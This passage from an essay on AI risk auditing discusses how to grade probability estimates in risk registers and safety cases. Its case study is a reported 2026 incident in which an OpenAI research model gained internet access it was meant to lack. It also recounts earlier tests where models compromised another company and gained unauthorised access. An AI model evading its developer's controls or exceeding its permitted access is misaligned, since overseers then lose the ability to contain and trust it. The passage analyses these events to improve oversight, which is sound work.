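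The problem is probably worse for risk registers than for accounts. A financial auditor can often establish that a figure is correct by investigating it, but a risk that doesn't happen this year may still have been real. Suppose an AI auditor persuades a developer to list ten independent risks, each with a 2% chance of happening within a year. Even if all her estimates are right, there is an 82% chance that none will happen, in which case her manager will see only the cost of the precautions.

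An auditor's employer could rate her reasoning when she makes the recommendation and use that rating for pay and promotion, without revising it once the outcome is known. This is a stronger safeguard than the prior approval that failed to protect auditors in the experiments, but nobody seems to have tested it.

An auditor who lists everything will never miss a risk, so the employer also needs her recorded probabilities to guard against this. If she gives each of 40 independent risks a 5% chance and none of them happens, her estimates may still have been right, because there would then have been a 13% chance of that result. If none of 100 such risks happens, that chance falls to 0.6%, and her estimates were almost certainly too high.

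### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

On 20 September 2026 an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access that the company had meant to prevent. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. In *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, Kahn (2026) reports that this was the company's second pause in under three months and the first such event it had disclosed since tightening its safeguards in August. Kahn notes that the full extent of that weekend's problems was unclear. Based on what OpenAI has disclosed, it is reasonable to call the event a near miss, and the company plainly didn't take it as a sign of safety.

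Documents from before 20 September show that OpenAI had considered this general kind of event. Its May framework listed "loss of control", which included models evading their developer's controls, among four categories of severe risk. By August there had been real cases. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI's models had compromised parts of another AI company, Hugging Face, during testing in July, and that Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access in tests after accidentally receiving an internet connection. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, described new controls intended to prevent unauthorised internet access.

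None of these OpenAI documents gives a probability for the event. The best clue to what the company believed is its safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models after agent bypasses internet* (2026), OpenAI reported afterwards that its safety case had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet".

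Staff may have put the chance that this assumption would fail at one in a thousand or at one in five, and those estimates would have called for very different precautions. The public record doesn't show whether an internal register listed the event, what probability anyone gave it, or whether someone proposed listing it and was overruled, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI underrated the risk or estimated it well and was unlucky.

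The events of July are a strong reason to think the assumption needed careful testing, and this criticism doesn't depend on hindsight because they happened before the near miss. But OpenAI had changed its controls since July, so those events don't show how likely another one was in September. Also, outsiders know about this assumption because it failed. If the safety case rested on 40 assumptions, each with a 2.5% chance of failing, its authors should have expected about one to fail.

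OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. Auditors could ask every developer to put a date and a probability beside each assumption in such documents. Six months later, they could grade all the estimates, including those for the assumptions that held.
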